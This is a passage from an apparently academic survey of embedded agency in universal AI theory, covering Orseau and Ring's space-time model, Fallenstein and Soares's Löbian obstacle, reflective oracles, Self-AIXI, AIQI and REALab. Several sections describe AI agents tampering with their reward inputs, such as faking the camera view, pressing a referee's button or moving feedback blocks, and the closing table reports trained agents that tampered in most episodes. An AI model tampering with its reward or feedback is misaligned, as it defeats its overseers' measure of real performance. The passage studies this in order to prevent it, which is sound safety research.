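The model drops the limit on computing steps because the world now determines how much computation the agent gets. The length limit l remains but applies only to the initial program. Without it, the best initial program might be infinitely long, because builders who know nothing about the world could always prepare for more possibilities. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits that programmers are willing to use. After the first step, the program may copy itself onto a second disk or lose half of the first. Hibbard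 points out that even the initial limit is unnecessary if the world is finite.

This model can represent an anvil that crushes the processor and leaves the disk intact. ρ then assigns high probability to a future in which the file never changes and the arm never moves. The model can also represent a processor so slow that the machine loses on time, so an agent can benefit from improving the hardware that runs it.

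Orseau and Ring picture the agent and its environment together as one Turing machine with several work tapes, one of which contains the agent. The machine reads and writes this tape like any other, whereas AIXI's environment cannot access AIXI's work tape.

### A heart in the Game of Life

Their other example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change by the same rule. In the best-known one, John Conway's Game of Life, each cell is live or dead. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell stays live if two or three are.

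The builders fill in a square of l cells, and the cells outside it may be in any state. The square contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at every step while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter from outside and destroy the heart.

Suppose the weights on the steps after the start are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A heart that survives for three steps scores 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.875, and one that lasts forever scores 1. The next table adds designs with invented probabilities.

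| Initial pattern | What happens to the heart | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived heart | Lost after three steps | 0.875 |
| Permanent heart | Lasts forever | 1 |
| Heart with no protection | Lasts forever with probability 0.6, otherwise lost after three steps | 0.95 |
| Heart with a shield | Lasts forever with probability 0.9, otherwise lost after two steps | 0.975 |
| Risky heart | Lasts forever with probability 0.5, otherwise lost after one step | 0.75 |

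With these weights, the best initial program is not always the one that maximises the expected number of steps for which the heart survives, although Orseau and Ring say it is. The risky heart has an infinite expected lifetime, yet it scores less than the heart that always dies after three steps, because all the steps after the tenth have a total weight of less than 0.001. Builders who want a long-lived agent need weights that fall more slowly. If the weights start at 0.01 and each is 99 per cent of the one before, the short-lived heart scores about 0.03 and the risky one 0.505.

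To survive, the pattern may have to learn where gliders come from and how to avoid them. It can rewrite everything except the heart, whereas the survival agent in Ring and Orseau's earlier paper counted any change to its program as death. The heart may also drift away from its original cells, and the line between the agent and its surroundings may disappear. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest treating πₜ as a window onto the part of the world that the utility function examines. This window can include the whole grid, so the builders could choose to count every live cell.

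### Where the reward went

The pattern receives no signal about whether its heart has survived. The utility function and the weights are part of the definition of V, and whoever defines the measure applies them to the history of the world. Orseau and Ring note that the agent need not represent them. A simple ring of cells that happens to block gliders could get the maximum score.

The model therefore has no reward channel, so forging a reward brings no advantage. If u counts games won on the board, putting a photograph under the draughts machine's camera does not change u. A program that spent its time holding up photographs would score badly, so it would not be π*.

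This gives us a way to rank programs, but it does not specify what a program pursues once somebody has built it. Suppose the builders are choosing between a program that tries to win games and one that tries to maximise the number in a register that the scoring program fills. Each wins 60 per cent of its games as long as the register is out of reach. The builders think there is a 5 per cent chance that the machine will find a loose panel with the register behind it. The program that maximises the register would then stop playing, so its expected share of wins is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and the other program ranks higher with 0.6.

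But the builders reach this ranking only if their ρ includes the loose panel. If they test both programs in a room without one, the results will be the same and they may install either program. They could use the formula to rule out the wrong program if they could calculate V, but they cannot do that for any realistic world.

The formula still contains a chooser outside the world, the person who picks π₁. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. They add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the world's initial conditions ultimately produce the agent. The formula does not represent the programmers' deliberations and treats π₁ as a free choice, as AIXI's recursion treats each action.

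### Whether the definition assumes too little

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. Hibbard had made a similar criticism. He considered the lack of assumptions a strength, because the framework can express any way of placing an agent in a world, but he thought it could not lead to a solution, because it gives no way to calculate ρ. Orseau and Ring themselves write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

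The space-time definition makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict than AIXI's does. AIXI's definition implies that the draughts machine will advance even when this shakes its memory loose. The space-time definition implies only that the best program does whatever scores highest. That program avoids the anvil if ρ makes anvils destructive and u depends on the machine still working, but the builders supplied both facts. Orseau and Ring prove no theorem about how the best program behaves.

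The definition is more useful as a specification. Orseau and Ring claim that it represents exactly what people are trying to do when they build a general AI, which is to find the best program they can write for the world they live in. AIXI's framework cannot express this aim, because its agent doesn't depend on the world for memory or computing time. It also cannot express questions about which processes could have produced an agent, because the agent exists from the first step. Orseau and Ring concede that their definition may be a step backwards from Russell's for narrow tasks, because it hides the loop of actions and observations.

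Hibbard proposed an agent that learns a model of itself. It calculates how much utility followed each of its past actions, learns to predict this value from the action, and then takes the action with the highest predicted value. The agent doesn't have to simulate its future self, which would be impractical if that self had a faster processor. It can instead estimate the benefit of a faster processor from the utility that followed earlier upgrades. Hibbard compares this to research that related a chess program's rating to its search depth, which lets engineers predict how strong a deeper-searching version will be before they build it. The agent has to survive damage to learn from it, so it could learn about loose memory boards more easily than about anvils.

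### Trusting a successor

An embedded agent computes using part of the world, so to predict the effects of its actions fully, it must also predict the effects of making the prediction. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by scoring complete programs from outside. The best program reasons about itself only as far as that helps, if at all.

A program deciding whether to rewrite itself has no outside scorer to rely on. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that it is in the same position as the programmers were when they chose π₁. An embedded agent has to establish that its successor will behave well, whereas AIXI takes its later choices for granted.

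Their model agent has a safe fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. This component suggests an action and must supply a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, then takes the action if the proof is valid and follows the fallback if not.

An action can include installing a successor with a new policy π′. The expected utility of such an action is

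EU(o, a) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ over o′ of P′(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

Here o is the present observation and o′ is the next one. P′(∗) is the probability that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down before the next step, and EU′∗ is the expected utility if it does. The draughts machine could use this term to account for the anvil, although the term doesn't describe what happens after it falls.

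Suppose the successor uses the same design, with its own component and fallback. To approve it, the agent must prove that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's fallback. The natural argument is that the successor departs from its fallback only when it has proved that the departure is no worse, and that whatever it can prove is true. But if both agents use the same axioms, the agent would have to prove from those axioms that everything they prove is true, which would also prove that they are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this kind can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

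By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "if this theory proves φ, then φ is true" also proves φ. Here φ would be the statement that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the agent could find a valid proof for any suggestion, however terrible. If the agent uses the standard axioms of set theory instead, it avoids this problem but cannot approve even an obviously safe rewrite by this argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

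Fallenstein and Soares also show what goes wrong when an agent trusts its successor too much, in what they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent's only goal is for somebody to press a button at some point. It can press the button now or wait until the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its successor will either press the button or have a proof that somebody will press it later. Waiting therefore seems just as good as pressing. But every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

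A small penalty for delay would make the agent press the button at once, but it would not remove the Löbian obstacle, because the agent still could not show that its successor's proofs are reliable. An agent limited to the standard axioms also presses the button, since it cannot prove that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not reintroduce the paradox.

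One partial solution uses a series of theories, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which adds the assumption that everything the previous theory proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and can approve no more. A more promising result by Fallenstein gives an endless series in which each theory proves that the next one is right about statements of the form "at every step, a certain checkable condition holds", such as the condition that the AI has not yet destroyed the world. The agent can then justify rewrites indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares adapt this to sums of weighted utilities like Orseau and Ring's, but they consider the general problem open.

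Gödel machines face the same obstacle because they also need to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying the same. A Gödel machine cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent and that its proofs would happen to lead it to an optimal policy without a rewrite.

Fallenstein and Soares concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. It is better suited to source code. A system that replaced proofs with probabilities had almost the same procrastination paradox. But the obstacle concerns agents that demand certainty about a successor of equal power. A draughts machine that switches to a new program because the new one won more test games does not need such a proof, though it has no guarantee.

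### Agents as patches of cells

The recent paper *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* also uses embedding, but to explain why an agent's capacity is limited. The big world hypothesis is the idea that the world is too large for any agent to learn a fixed best policy, so an agent with limited capacity should keep adapting. Earlier work imposed limits on the agent by hand, for example on its memory or energy. In this paper, the agent is limited because it is a finite part of the world.

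The paper's environments can run any program, and every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells. The Game of Life has both properties. An embedded agent is a finite set of cells divided into inputs, outputs and an internal state, and the world's rule updates all of them.

If the inputs include every outside cell that can affect the internal state over some number of steps, the setup is equivalent to an ordinary agent acting in a partly hidden environment. The usual division between agent and environment can therefore still describe a region of the grid, but it does not protect the agent. If a glider wrecks the internal cells, the glider is treated as an input and the damage as an update of the internal state. The definition also fixes which cells belong to the agent, so it would no longer cover a heart that drifted out of them.

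The agent's goal in this paper is "interactivity" rather than an outside reward. Interactivity is the difference between the complexity of the agent's future behaviour on its own and the complexity of that behaviour given the past.

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

The second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour when given the past behaviour as input. Suppose the behaviour consists of 1,000 binary symbols. The figures for K are rough and in bits.

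| Future behaviour | K(future) | K(future \| past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 zeros | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 1,000 new coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A repeat of 1,000 earlier coin tosses | 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

The paper proposes, as a speculative thesis, that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting. The repeated coin tosses are a reason to doubt this, because a machine could get this high score by replaying a recording. But it would need enough memory to store the recording, which fits the paper's theorem that an agent's capacity limits its maximum interactivity.

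Since no program can calculate K in general, the paper's learning algorithm uses prediction errors instead. It scores the agent by the difference between the errors of a predictor frozen at the present moment and those of a predictor that keeps learning. An agent whose predictor stops learning therefore scores zero, as would an agent replaying a recording it can already predict.

In the experiments, the agent observed only its own actions. Deep linear networks, which have many layers but can compute only linear functions, maintained their interactivity by producing slowly changing waves of actions. Networks with ReLU, a common nonlinear component, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear networks raised their interactivity considerably, while widening the layers raised it only a little.

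These experiments test continual learning, not physical vulnerability. The networks ran on ordinary computers, outside any simulated grid, and nothing could damage them. The paper uses the Game of Life only to show that suitable environments exist.

### Valuing computations instead of percepts

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, base an agent's values on computations instead of percepts. Their agent's losses depend on which programs the universe runs and what those programs output, and the agent locates itself by working out where the universe runs the agent's source code. ("Infra-Bayesian" means that the agent considers a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst.) They argue that a Cartesian agent gives too much weight to theories in which its own inputs are special. Such an agent might take seriously the idea that the laws of physics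 will change if somebody throws a towel over its camera, because "all pixels are black" is a short description of its input. A physical description of the same event is long, so the new agent gives that idea little weight. However, the original version requires that running more computations never makes things worse. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must then regard death as the worst outcome, although people can easily imagine worse ones, and Kosoy considers this the strongest objection to the framework. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2025) removes this requirement with new definitions. Neither version prevents input tampering by itself. If a draughts machine values the computation in which its own program receives a picture of a won game, putting a photograph of one under its camera makes the universe run that computation.

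## AIXI variants that predict their own actions

Kosoy and Appel replaced percepts with computations so that the agent's model of the world would include the agent. Other theorists have tried a smaller change, keeping AIXI's histories of actions and percepts but letting the hypotheses predict the actions too. The agent then has beliefs about what it will do, just as it has beliefs about what its opponent will do. The main difficulty is that AIXI's hypotheses are too simple to describe AIXI.

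### Why AIXI cannot contain itself

AIXI's environments are lower semicomputable, so a program can approximate their probabilities from below. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute because they depend on a comparison. To choose between advancing and exchanging, the draughts machine must determine which move has the higher value. As a program runs longer to refine its estimates of both values, the move with the higher estimate may change many times, and the program can never determine whether the latest change was the last.

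Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, note that exact AIXI is not even limit computable, so no program can make a series of guesses at AIXI's next action that always settles on the right one. A version that accepts any action within a small margin of the best is limit computable, but it is still outside the class of environments that AIXI considers.

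AIXI's hypotheses therefore don't include any world that contains an AIXI. If two draughts machines both run AIXI and play each other, neither has a hypothesis that describes its opponent correctly. The theorem that AIXI's predictions approach the truth does not apply in this case, because it requires the true environment to have some weight from the start, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

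Adding the missing hypothesis by hand does not work. If the designers of machine A add machine B's policy to A's class, A's predictions change, and so does its best policy. When B's designers add A's new policy to B's class, B's best policy changes too, so the policy that A's designers added is out of date. The designers need a class that already contains the best policies of agents that use it. A single machine also needs such a class to predict itself.

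### When an action counts as evidence

The most direct approach is to ignore this difficulty. Wyeth and Hutter observe that theorists had usually assumed, without analysing it in detail, that this approach would fail. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, they define joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's universal distribution to the whole history as a single sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, so each hypothesis predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

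Before joint AIXI predicts the next percept, it updates its beliefs on the action it is considering. A hypothesis ν gets the weight

w(ν | h a) = w(ν) · ν(h a) / ξ(h a)

where ν(h a) is the probability that ν gave to the entire history h followed by the action a, and ξ is the mixture of all the hypotheses. In ordinary AIXI, a hypothesis gains or loses weight only through its predictions of percepts. In joint AIXI, it also gains weight if it expected the agent to do what the agent is about to do.

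Suppose the draughts machine comes from a workshop that builds aggressive machines for clubs of bold players and cautious machines for clubs of careful players. The machine has no record of which kind it is. The numbers below are invented.

| | Aggressive machine, bold opponents | Cautious machine, careful opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the machine advances | 0.9 | 0.1 |
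| Chance of winning after advancing | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance of winning after exchanging | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Ordinary AIXI leaves the weights at 0.5 and calculates a 0.6 probability of winning if it advances and 0.7 if it exchanges, so it exchanges. Joint AIXI treats advancing as evidence that it is probably in a club of bold players, who are easier to beat. If it advances, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and its estimated chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. If it exchanges, the weights are reversed and the estimate is 0.54. Joint AIXI therefore advances, although exchanging gives a better chance of winning against either kind of opponent.

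Joint AIXI follows what philosophers call evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, and here it favours exchanging. The example makes the evidential rule look foolish, since the machine cannot change which club it is in, but the rule looks better when the world contains copies of the agent.

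### Failing to learn a copying machine

Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's distribution can fail to learn Legg and Hutter's simple environment, in which the reward equals the agent's choice of 0 or 1. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the distribution assigns to the true rewards, given those actions, falls to zero as the sequence grows. Under ordinary AIXI's mixture, this probability never falls below some fixed positive number, because the mixture includes the hypothesis that the reward copies the action, which is always right in this environment.

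Every hypothesis in joint AIXI must assign probabilities to the actions as well as the rewards, so none consists of the copying rule alone. One hypothesis might be "the actions are coin tosses and each reward copies the action". It loses half its probability at every step, however well it predicts the rewards, so other hypotheses can gain weight by predicting the actions better.

The theorem comes from earlier work by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane on predicting selected bits of a sequence. They asked whether the universal distribution can learn a pattern in some positions when an adversary fills in the others. They found a binary sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before it, but the probability that the universal distribution assigns to these repeated bits does not converge to 1. The sequence must be uncomputable, since the universal distribution learns every computable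 one.

Wyeth and Hutter also conclude that joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment in the class, for every sequence of actions, if it uses Solomonoff normalisation, which rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. This follows because the normalised distribution learns to predict any bits that a program can calculate from the earlier ones, whatever the adversary puts in the other positions. Wyeth and Hutter think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled the question.

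The two theorems together imply that joint AIXI fails in the copying environment because of missing probability, which comes from programs that stop printing. Normalisation fixes the problem without changing the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong rewards, so the wrong reward's share must already have been vanishing. Joint AIXI therefore does learn that the reward will copy its action if a reward arrives, but it keeps assigning non-negligible probability to no reward arriving. If missing probability means death, the adversary has found a series of harmless actions that repeatedly makes the agent expect to die.

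Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses the actions because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than its hypotheses. None of the hypotheses generates joint AIXI's actions, so it is hard to prove anything useful about those actions. But joint AIXI would choose its own actions, and it might never produce the adversary's sequence. It is not known whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments with its own choices.

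They also describe a compromise in which the agent takes the same joint hypotheses but weights each one only by how well it predicted the percepts, given the actions. This mixture gives every series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives it, so the new mixture cannot fail on the copying machine. However, the agent's past actions no longer affect the weights.

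### A question about itself

A better solution would include the agent in its own hypotheses. Computer scientists often study uncomputable problems by giving programs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A halting oracle can tell whether an ordinary program will ever stop, but not whether a program that uses the oracle will. That would require a stronger oracle, and programs that use the stronger oracle would require an even stronger one.

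In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved that a single oracle can be enough if it can answer some questions at random. Their reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p, and it may randomise if the probability is exactly p.

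Meulemans and colleagues illustrate why randomness is necessary with a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than one half. The program outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

| How the oracle answers | Program's chance of outputting 1 | Is the answer consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0 | No, the chance is below one half |
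| Always no | 1 | No, the chance is above one half |
| Yes or no, by a fair coin toss | One half | Yes, the oracle may randomise at exactly one half |

An agent can use such an oracle to compare actions. If values lie between 0 and 1, a program can output 1 with probability (1 + V(advance) − V(exchange))/2. In the draughts example with two moves left, advancing was worth 0.78 and exchanging 0.75, so the probability is 0.515. The agent asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half, the oracle answers yes, and the agent advances. If the two moves had equal values, a random answer would break the tie.

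A program with access to the oracle can make AIXI's choice. Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor used this to define reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses are also programs with access to the oracle, so they include environments that contain another reflective AIXI. Two draughts machines of this kind can learn to predict each other because each starts with some probability on the true hypothesis.

The oracle is uncomputable, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed in 2016 that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Reflective AIXI therefore has an anytime algorithm, which can give an answer whenever it is stopped and improves the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no one has shown as good a result for AIXI itself, and they consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

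The reflective oracle also changes how an agent can represent death. The earlier program that prints 1 on heads and runs forever on tails outputs 1 half the time and never outputs 0. The oracle can treat it as a program that outputs 1 with any fixed probability from 0.5 to 1 and outputs 0 the rest of the time, which leaves no probability that it outputs nothing. An agent whose hypotheses the oracle has completed in this way can still predict endless zeros after an anvil falls, but it cannot predict that its percepts will end.

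Reflective AIXI also reopens the argument about whether a machine would decide that its choices are useless. Wyeth answered Christiano partly by arguing that no program in AIXI's class could reproduce AIXI's calculation from the physics of the processor, but some programs can if they have a reflective oracle. A hypothesis that treats the chosen action as a free input is probably still shorter than these programs, so it may keep most of the weight. Whether the machine would decide that its choices are useless now depends on program lengths that nobody has worked out.

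### Predicting the next move instead of planning it

Reflective AIXI can model other agents like itself, but it still treats its own next action as coming from outside the world. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a second mixture, ζ, over the policies that it might be following. It updates its beliefs about the environment from its percepts and its beliefs about its policy from its actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest Q(h, a), the expected reward given the history h if it takes action a now and then acts as ζ predicts.

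AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. Self-AIXI instead predicts its later actions, and those predictions can change what it chooses now. In the draughts example, exchanging first wins with probability 0.75, while the value of advancing depends on what the machine predicts it will do after the opponent's reply.

| Forecast of the second move after advancing | Value of advancing | First move |
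|---|---|---|
| The better move for each reply | 0.78 | Advance |
| Advance again, whatever the reply | 0.74 | Exchange |
| Advance or exchange by a coin toss | 0.54 | Exchange |

The middle forecast is correct if advancing shakes the memory board loose and the machine then always advances again. If a technician refits the board between games, Self-AIXI can learn from its record that it has always followed an advance with another advance. It then exchanges first, as the recomputing AIXI does.

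A new machine that has no idea how it will play after advancing, and so forecasts a coin toss, may choose to exchange. If it always exchanges, it never finds out that it would have played well. Catt and colleagues rely on the machine noticing a more general pattern, which is that it has repeatedly picked the action with the highest Q. Once ζ predicts that the machine will keep doing so, looking one step ahead amounts to looking two steps ahead, then three, and so on. They prove that Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI if two conditions hold.

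One condition is that ζ includes Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and colleagues did not show that any suitable class of policies meets this condition. Meulemans and colleagues used reflective oracles to show that one does, and Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor reached a similar result at about the same time.

The other condition is roughly that the agent predicts its own actions not much worse after an unusual action than after an ordinary one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that mixtures based on program length fail this condition. In their counterexample, the agent has a dogmatic belief, which is a false belief about untried actions that keeps it from ever trying them. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead does not help, and their guarantee applies to agents that plan further ahead over time.

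Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, report a proof that Self-AIXI gets arbitrarily close to optimal behaviour without this condition. Both results can be right only if they concern different versions of the agent. Random exploration, which Kim and Lee's own agent relies on, could explain the difference because it eventually tests any false belief about an untried action.

That agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It uses many rules that predict its total reward over the next H steps from the history and a possible action, weighted by how well they have predicted it so far. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, its expected reward from its current situation eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best any policy could get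 from there. The proof requires a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can again provide.

The theorem guarantees optimal behaviour only from the situation the agent has already reached. Suppose AIQI picks at random once in 100 steps and one of its ten actions drops an anvil on the cabinet. The chance of a random anvil is then 0.001 per step, or about 63 per cent over 1,000 steps. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because all policies are equally good for a machine that can no longer affect anything. Meulemans and colleagues note that active exploration in general secures optimal behaviour in the long run but may also incapacitate the agent.

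### Universes that include the agent

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself apart from its beliefs about the world. If it learns that it plays aggressively, it learns nothing about its opponent, even if the opponent runs the same program. Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that combine the two sets of beliefs in a mixture of universes, ρ. A universe λ is a probability distribution over whole histories, so it contains an agent part, which gives the probability of each action, and an environment part, which gives the probability of each percept. The agent updates ρ on both its actions and its percepts.

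This is the same kind of joint prediction as joint AIXI's, but Meulemans and colleagues choose a class of universes wide enough to contain their agents. A program in the agent's own class therefore generates its actions, so the adversary's sequence is no longer a problem. They prove that if ρ gives positive weight to the true universe, ρ's predictions of the agent's actions and percepts converge to the truth.

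Unlike AIXI's true environment, the true universe depends on the agent. If the designers change the agent's prior, the agent acts differently, which changes the true universe it has to learn.

Meulemans and colleagues build the class in two ways, one with a reflective oracle and the other with a new oracle called the reflective universal inductor. The new oracle answers questions about the mixture itself, such as whether the next bit is 1 with probability greater than p. Programs in the mixture may consult the oracle, so the mixture has to predict programs that depend on its own predictions. They prove that such an oracle exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, it does not fill in missing probability. But all agents that use it must share a prior, and they can ask only a limited number of questions per step, so they can only approximate AIXI's unlimited planning.

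What distinguishes these agents from AIXI is the link between their beliefs about themselves and about the rest of the world. Meulemans and colleagues measure this link by

S(λ) = log [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where π is the agent part of λ, ν is its environment part, and w is the prior weight of each. If the agent considers the two parts independent, S is zero for every universe. The best planner of this kind then acts exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent with beliefs about environments only. A prior based on program length never makes them independent, because a program can describe two similar things more briefly than two different ones.

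### Playing against a copy

The twin prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effect the link can have. Two copies of the same AI each choose once, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives one copy's payoff.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting gives a copy 1 more unit of reward than cooperating, whatever the other copy does. An agent that treats its own choice as independent of the other's therefore defects, and both copies get 1. An agent that is certain the other will choose as it does cooperates, because mutual cooperation gives it 2 and mutual defection gives it 1.

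An agent will usually be uncertain whether the other player is a copy. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 if the other player is unrelated and raises it by 1 if the other player is a copy. So an evidential agent that cares only about the current round cooperates when it thinks the other player is a copy with probability above one half.

Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated version, in which two identical agents don't know that they are identical. Each starts with a probability α that the other has the same policy, and otherwise regards the other's policy as an independent draw from the prior. The agents always make the same move, and every match is evidence for the copy hypothesis. If the chance that a random policy would have defected in every round so far is m, then a history of joint defection has probability m if the two are copies and m² if they are unrelated. The probability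 of a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α) · m)

Suppose α is 0.1. The values of m below are invented.

| Rounds of joint defection | m | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.18 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.41 | Defect |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.53 | Cooperate |

From then on, both cooperate in every round. But m can stop falling, because some policies in the prior always defect. If these policies make up 4 per cent of the prior, agents with an α below about 0.038 never cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues call both outcomes subjective embedded equilibria, meaning that each agent does what is best according to its beliefs and sees nothing that contradicts them.

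They argue that α should be large because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They suggest this matters in practice because developers are deploying many AI agents based on the same model.

The same link between action and belief can also trap an agent that believes doing anything unusual is a sign of living in a universe with low rewards. The agent then never does anything unusual, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the belief. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some prior makes that policy look best to the agent. The draughts machine in the workshop example made a mild form of this mistake when it advanced in order to be in the right club.

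### What these agents can represent

Meulemans and colleagues call their agents embedded because the agents' hypotheses include the agents themselves. "Embedded" means less here than in Demski and Garrabrant's account of Emmy, who is made of ordinary parts and is smaller than her world. The agent part of a universe is only a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. A program in the class may simulate the cabinet, its processor and its power supply to produce those probabilities, but the definition doesn't require it to.

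Even so, the agent can represent some internal changes that AIXI cannot. In one universe, the agent part might play well until an anvil falls and then never move again. In another, it might forget the opponent's reply whenever it advances. The agent can assign weight to these universes and learn from its own recorded moves which is right.

Whether it uses what it learns depends on how it plans. The best planner in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* evaluates a policy π by the formula

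ρ^π(history) = product over t of π(aₜ | earlier history) · ρ(eₜ | earlier history, aₜ)

The percept predictions come from ρ and all the actions come from π, so the calculation doesn't use the agent's forecast of its own behaviour. With the loose memory board, this agent may correctly predict that it will advance twice. But it makes the same mistake as AIXI and still values advancing at 0.78, because it evaluates a policy that answers each reply with the better move.

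A version that looks one step ahead and relies on its forecast after that gets 0.74 and exchanges, as Self-AIXI does. If it looks two steps ahead, it assumes the best second move and advances again. The convergence results depend on looking further ahead, but here doing so removes the protection that self-prediction offered. AIQI avoids the problem after enough games, because the totals it learns to predict already reflect whatever the damaged machine did next.

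None of these agents handles interference with its current choice well. In the lamp game, where a surgeon flips the machine's choice before the machine records it, Self-AIXI would behave like empirical Sarsa. It would learn that it always moves right when the lamp is on, and it might avoid rooms with a lamp, but with the lamp on it would still choose left.

All the theorems about these agents' behavior also assume that their policies are computed correctly from a complete history. The model class can include a universe in which the machine running the agent is damaged, and an undamaged predictor would learn it, but the machine itself has to make its predictions with the damaged processor.

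Only some versions of these agents can represent their own end. With the reflective universal inductor, Meulemans and colleagues can assign the missing probability to a special symbol that represents the universe and the agent ceasing to exist. A universe can then stop before an action as well as before a percept, which models an anvil hitting the processor more closely than anything in AIXI's class does. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an ending implicitly counts as a reward of 0.

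Self-prediction does not prevent input tampering. Reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI, AIQI and the embedded agents all try to maximise a sum of rewards that they read from their percepts, so an agent that expects to gain by pressing the referee's button will predict that it will press it.

All of these agents also have unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as the main limitation of reflective AIXI. In Orseau and Ring's space-time model, the world determines how much computation an agent can do, but reflective AIXI's oracle answers instantly without using any of the agent's computing power. It is therefore unclear how reflective AIXI would treat a chance to improve itself.

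## Trained agents that can reach their feedback

AIXI and its variants maximise reward because their definitions require it. Engineers instead train neural networks by running them on a task and adjusting millions of internal numbers according to the results. Such a network might ignore a reward channel it could reach, and only experiments can show whether the network behaves as the formal models predict.

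### Feedback stored in a pair of blocks

In most training environments, the agent's actions cannot affect how the reward gets from the simulator to the learning algorithm. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world, built at DeepMind, where the agent's actions can affect all of its feedback. The feedback passes through registers, and a typical register is a pair of blocks lying among the other objects. At each step, a feedback provider writes a number by moving one block, called the offset block, and the agent reads the number from the distance between the two.

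The agent can push either block or carry it away. If it moves the offset block, only the next reading is wrong, because the provider then repositions that block. If it moves the other one, the base block, every later reading is wrong. Kumar and colleagues write the number the agent reads as

observed feedback = c(next state, query, true feedback)

where the query is whatever the agent has asked about. The function c does the same job as Ring and Orseau's delusion box, but the agent has to operate it by moving blocks.

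In the main task, the agent walks around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. The researchers judge the agent by the apples it collects, not by what it reads from the blocks.

The network that chooses the moves and the algorithm that trains it both run outside the simulated room. An agent in REALab can therefore tamper with its inputs but can't change the network or the algorithm.

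### Which agents moved the blocks

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of agent on this task in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They counted an episode as tampering if the number written to the register and the number read from it ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by a secure route | 6% | 14.8 |
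| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Reward read from the blocks, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
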